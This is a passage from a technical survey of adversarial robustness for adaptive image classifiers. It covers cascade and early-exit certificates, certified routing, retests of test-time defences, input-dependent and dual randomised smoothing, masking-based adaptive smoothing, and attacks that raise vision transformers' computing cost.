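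Suppose the inputs lie on a line and the required radius is 1. Network A classifies inputs above −0.1 as "dog" and those below as "cat". Network B classifies inputs below 1.5 as "cat" and those above as "dog". At input 0, A's boundary is only 0.1 away, so A can't certify its output, but B certifies "cat" and the cascade returns that as certified. If an attacker moves the input to 0.95, A's boundary is 1.05 away, so A certifies "dog" and the cascade outputs "dog". The cascade's certificate at 0 is therefore false, even though each network's own certificates are correct.

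Mangal and colleagues built an attack to find such inputs and ran it on existing cascades for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In the worst case, a cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 97% had 11% accuracy under attack. A cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its single best network.

A valid certificate can prove either that the network's choice of configuration stays the same throughout the radius, or that every configuration the attacker could trigger gives the same label. Both approaches would work for early exits. Suppose a network stops at the first classifier whose margin exceeds 0.3, and every classifier has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1. A change of length $r$ then alters any margin by at most $\sqrt2\,r$. If the first classifier predicts "cat" with a margin of 0.5, the network still stops there and predicts "cat" after any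 change shorter than (0.5 − 0.3)/√2, or about 0.14. If all the later classifiers also predict "cat" with a margin of at least 0.5, the radius grows to about 0.35, but checking this requires running the whole network, so exiting early saves no computation.

No certificate of this kind for early-exit networks seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The theory in *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?* (2026) covers performance on new data, not under attack.

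### Certified routing

Routing does have valid certificates. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combined a small certified network with a large, accurate one that has no certificate. With $S(x)$ equal to 1 if the selector picks the certified network and 0 otherwise, the system computes

$$F(x)=S(x)\,F_{\text{certified}}(x)+(1-S(x))\,F_{\text{accurate}}(x).$$

An image gets a certificate only if it is proven that, within the radius, the selector keeps choosing the certified network and that network keeps its label. The certified radius is the smaller of the radius proven for the selector's choice and the radius proven for the network's label. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the system had 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy.

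Horváth, Müller and colleagues extended this to ImageNet in *Robust and Accurate* (2022) by using randomised smoothing for both the selector and the certified network. Their selector measures the entropy of the certified network's label probabilities, which is low when one label dominates. Images with entropy below a threshold go to the certified network, and the rest go to EfficientNet-B7, an ordinary network. Each of the two certificates gets half the permitted chance of failure. The table gives results in per cent for noise of 0.5.

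| Entropy threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 | Provably sent to the smoothed network at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 62.8 |
| 1.0 | 57.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 100.0 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the system loses only 3.4 points of clean accuracy compared with EfficientNet-B7 alone, but it provably sends only 45% of unaltered images to the smoothed network. Most of the others get their label from a network with no defence, which a white-box attacker could probably fool almost every time. Routing therefore lets a user decide how many images to protect, without making the accurate network any more robust. Routing is still useful because the selector is good at finding images that the smoothed network can handle. At this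 threshold, 89% of the images that it provably sends there at a radius of 1.0 also get a correct, certified label.

### Test-time defences under stronger attacks

Most defences that optimise at test time have no certificate, so the evidence for their robustness comes from testing them with attacks. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine of them on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. In the table, "static" is the robust accuracy of the same network without adaptation, and the last column is the time per prediction relative to that network. The ℓ∞ budget is 2/255 in the second row and 8/255 in all others.

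| What the defence does for each image | Reported (%) | Retested (%) | Static (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a stabilised differential equation | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrects the activations in every layer | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Alters the image to raise the loss summed over all labels | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Alters the image to raise confidence in the predicted label | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
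| Alters the image until transformed copies get similar scores | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Alters the image with a jointly trained helper network | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Alters the image until a detector finds no attack | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Restores the image's natural structure by contrastive learning | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

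Every defence was weaker than reported. Four lowered their network's robustness, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The generative model raised robustness the most, from zero to 33.7%, but ordinary adversarial training does better without the extra time per prediction.

The defence that raises confidence in the predicted label could not help, because if an attack has already changed the label, the defence only raises confidence in the wrong one. It appeared to work because very high confidence flattens the loss, which leaves gradient attacks with little gradient to use. Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label, and got the same 66.6% with and without the defence.

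Some of the original tests had a simpler fault. The researchers attacked the static network with AutoAttack and gave the resulting images to the adaptive one. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and the static networks were already robust, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. For the differential-equation defence, this procedure gave 60.9% robust accuracy. Replacing the unaltered images with ones that maximised the static network's loss lowered the figure to 52.2%.

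Attacking the optimisation directly is harder, because gradients can vanish or explode over many steps. To attack the defence that compares transformed copies, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images. This steered the entire optimisation towards a wrong label and reduced the defence's accuracy to 3.7%.

### Why a separate noise level for each image breaks the proof

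The smoothing certificate assumes that an image and its altered version get the same noise level σ. If σ depends on the input, an attacker can break this assumption by altering the image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) notes that methods which restore a valid proof lose performance as a result.

A small difference in noise level is easy to detect when an image has many pixels. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 nearly always has a Euclidean length between 26.5 and 29, and noise with σ = 0.45 nearly always has one between 24 and 26. A base classifier could therefore answer "cat" on almost all noisy copies with σ = 0.5 and "dog" on almost all with σ = 0.45, even if the attacker barely changed the image. In that case, a 99.9% vote for "cat" would give no robustness guarantee.

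Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) worked out how similar the levels must be. Suppose the winning label has a vote share of $p_A$ at the original image, which has $d$ values and noise $\sigma_0$, and the altered version has a lower noise level $\sigma_1$. The vote share can't certify the altered version if

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}<\sqrt{1-2\sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-p_A)}{d}}}.$$

For a 90% vote on CIFAR-10, the right-hand side is 0.97. A slightly sharper version of the theorem gives these minimum ratios:

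| Vote share | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 99.9% | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

On ImageNet, even a difference of less than 1% between the noise levels (σ) used for two images makes a certificate impossible. This limit applies even when the attacker hardly changes the image, so certifying a useful radius requires noise levels that are even closer. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that several earlier methods, which chose the best σ for each test image separately, reported invalid certificates. One group later repaired its method by storing past test inputs and fixing a noise level around each, but the answer for a new image can then depend on which images were tested before it.

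Súkeník and colleagues also built a valid method that sets the noise level σ from the average distance between an image and its nearest training images. It lets σ change by only about 1% or 2% per unit of ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10, it certified more images than a constant σ when the base noise was 0.12 or 0.25, but generally fewer at 0.5. The differences in clean accuracy were within the variation between runs. Numerical problems kept the method from running on ImageNet.

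### Certifying the noise level itself

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids the limit by treating the choice of noise level as a classification task. One smoothed network picks σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and certifies that its choice stays the same within a radius $R_\sigma$. A second smoothed network uses that σ to classify the image and certifies its label within a radius $R_c$. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two certificates' failure probabilities add.

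Inside this radius σ is constant, so the usual proof applies. Two images can have very different noise levels if they are far enough apart, but an image close to where σ changes gets only a small radius. The same argument also certifies routing among several smoothed networks, with a different expert network for each noise level. Sun and colleagues checked their proofs by computer in Lean.

The table gives their certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent. Multiscale is an earlier method that uses the largest noise level at which it can certify the image.

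| ℓ2 radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Multiscale | Dual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4 | 56.0 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 55.8 | 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 52.4 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 48.0 |
| 1.5 | 34.8 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 33.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 17.0 |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at the three middle radii. But at every radius in the table, one of the fixed levels does better than dual smoothing, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned only the classifier in the dual system. A fixed level is therefore the better choice for a user who cares about one radius. Dual smoothing suits someone who wants reasonable results across small and large radii, but it requires about 60% more computation.

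### Adaptive randomised smoothing

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) allows much more flexible adaptation, provided the network bases its choices only on information that already contains noise. The procedure has $k$ steps. Step $i$ computes a function of the image and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The choice of function may depend on the image only through the noisy results of earlier steps. A final classifier uses all the results to choose a label, and the prediction is the label chosen most often over many repetitions of the whole procedure.

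This avoids the problem that Súkeník and colleagues found. Given the same result from the first step, the second step does the same thing whether or not the image was attacked. The attack can influence the choice only by changing how likely each result of the first step is, and the first step's noise limits that change.

The proof comes from differential privacy. For an attack of length $r$, let $\mu_i=r/\sigma_i$ measure how easily someone could tell the original from the altered image by step $i$ alone. The composition theorem states that all the steps together reveal no more than a single step with

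$$\mu=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\dots+\mu_k^2}=r\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^k\frac1{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The steps are therefore equivalent to one look at the image with noise σ, where $1/\sigma^2=\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2$. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the vote shares of the two leading labels, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^k 1/\sigma_i^2}}.$$

Adapting does not reduce the radius in this formula, because the best average of $k$ non-adaptive looks at the image gives exactly the same σ and radius.

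Lyu and colleagues used two steps to protect images against ℓ∞ attacks:

1. Add noise of $\sigma_1$ to the image.
2. From this noisy image, have a network predict a mask, which gives each pixel value a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the original image by the mask and add fresh noise. Its standard deviation is $\sigma_2\|w\|_2/\sqrt d$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $d$ is their number.
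4. Average the two noisy images, giving more weight at each pixel to the clearer one, and classify the result.

Suppose the total noise budget is σ = 0.5 and the first step uses $\sigma_1=1.0$. Since $1/0.5^2=4$, the first step uses 1 of this total, leaving 3 for the second, so $\sigma_2=1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and removes the rest, $\|w\|_2/\sqrt d$ is one half, and the noise in the second step falls to 0.289. Averaging with the first noisy image lowers it to 0.277 on the kept pixels. Ordinary smoothing with the same guarantee would add noise of 0.5 to every pixel.

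The noise can be lower because the mask removes part of the attack. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. A mask that keeps a quarter of the values reduces this length to 0.87, so half the noise hides the change equally well. But an ℓ2 attacker limited to a change of length 0.5 can put all of it into the values that the mask keeps, so the noise can't be reduced.

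The formula for the ℓ∞ radius divides by $\sqrt d$ with or without the mask, but the mask can increase the radius by making the image clearer and so raising the vote for the predicted class. With σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, a 90% vote certifies an ℓ∞ radius of about 3/255. If the clearer image raises the vote to 99%, the radius grows to 5.4/255.

### Where the mask helps

Lyu and colleagues first designed a test that favours masking. They placed each CIFAR-10 image at a random position along the edge of a larger, irrelevant background, then classified it using the same noise level in both steps. With a 96 × 96 background and σ = 1.0, their method's clean accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 41.3% for the best rival method and 33.8% for ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10 images without a background, which have little that a mask can safely remove, its clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 64.0%, compared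 with 63.6% for ordinary smoothing and 64.8% for a fixed mask learned during training.

CelebA, a collection of face photographs, is a more natural test. Lyu and colleagues cropped the photographs so that the mouth's position varied, and the task was to tell whether the mouth was slightly open. At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy rose from 91.0% to 94.3%, and certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of about 1/255 rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy rose by 7.7 points.

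The gains on ImageNet were small. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.5% at a radius of about 0.25/255. At σ = 1.0, it rose from 21.7% to 23.1% at about 1.3/255. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is about three times the larger radius, so masking reduces the dimension penalty but doesn't overcome it.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for ordinary smoothing. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 200 images and allowed each certificate a 5% chance of failure, compared with the 0.1% that Cohen and colleagues used. The gains on backgrounds and faces are too large for these settings to explain, but differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

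### Guided diffusion

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to a diffusion model and certifies robustness to ℓ2 attacks. The model starts from pure noise rather than a noisy copy of the image, and runs for 20 steps. At each step, the method moves the model's current estimate of the clean image partway towards the real image. The model then adds fresh noise, which limits how much this guidance reveals about the real image.

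The amount of noise in each step depends on the earlier steps, so nobody can list all the $\sigma_i$ in advance. Shpilevskiy and colleagues therefore use a privacy filter, which adds up how much each step reveals about the original image and stops the guidance before the total exceeds a limit set at the start. After that, the model finishes the image without using the original again. The certificate is the same as for ordinary smoothing with the chosen total noise σ.

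The experiments used 250 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy is reported only at radius 0, where the correct label must win the vote with statistical confidence. The "five votes" methods classify five denoised images for each noisy sample and take the most common label.

| Method | σ = 1.0 (%) | σ = 1.5 (%) | σ = 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising, not adaptive | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
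| Many-step denoising, not adaptive, five votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Guided denoising, five votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |

Guidance did worse at the lowest noise level. At the higher levels it beat one-step denoising by five to eight points, but many-step denoising with five votes achieved most of that gain without adapting. Guidance led that method by 1.2 and 0.8 points, or three and two images out of 250, which is too little to show that adapting improved the certificates.

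### Attacks on computing cost

An attacker may want to make a network slow instead of wrong. The DeepSloth attack keeps an early-exit network's confidence low at the intermediate classifiers, so the network has to run to the end. Other attacks target vision transformers that drop unimportant image patches as they run. DeSparsify, for example, uses PGD to make all the patches look equally important while trying to keep the predicted label unchanged. The network then processes patches it would otherwise drop, which can slow a surveillance camera or drain a battery.

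In *MOAT* (August 2026), Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed a defence that alters each image before the transformer receives it. It resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and applies JPEG compression. They tested it on 500 ImageNet images against the DeSparsify attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Computation is given in billions of arithmetic operations per image.

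| Situation | DeiT-Small: computation | Accuracy (%) | DeiT-Tiny: computation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patches kept | 4.54 | 83.3 | 1.23 | 78.8 |
| Patches dropped | 3.12 | 83.5 | 0.83 | 79.0 |
| Under attack | 3.98 | 65.1 | 1.05 | 55.4 |
| Under attack, with the defence | 3.26 | 73.7 | 0.87 | 64.8 |
| No attack, with the defence | 3.16 | 76.5 | 0.83 | 67.4 |

The defence recovers most of the lost savings, but it lowers clean accuracy by 7 points on the larger transformer and nearly 12 on the smaller one. With a milder setting on DeiT-Small, clean accuracy stayed at 79.1% and the attack cancelled 12.1% of the savings, compared with 7.5% for the standard setting and 60.6% without the defence.

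These results may not hold against an attacker who prepares for the defence. Goyal and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the transformer and its rule for dropping patches, but they don't mention the resizing, filtering or compression when they describe this attacker. The techniques that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018 to defeat random resizing and several image transformations could also work here.

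The simplest guarantee on running time is a fixed limit. Token capping sets a maximum number of patches that a transformer may keep, which limits the computation an attack can cause. The cap can lower accuracy on complicated images that need more patches. Goyal and colleagues name adversarial training as the only other earlier defence against these attacks, and it gives partial protection with no guarantee.

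Some of the label certificates in this section also limit running time indirectly, although they were not designed to. If a selector provably makes the same choice throughout a radius, no attack within that radius can send the image to a slower network. In the early-exit example, the radius of 0.14 also guarantees that the network stops at the same layer. The larger radius of 0.35 guarantees only the label, so an attacker could still make the network run to the end. Certification time can also vary. Multiscale takes 14, 28 or 42 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, depending on how many noise levels it has to try, so an attacker might be able to triple its running time without changing any label. Dual smoothing takes about 23 seconds for every image.
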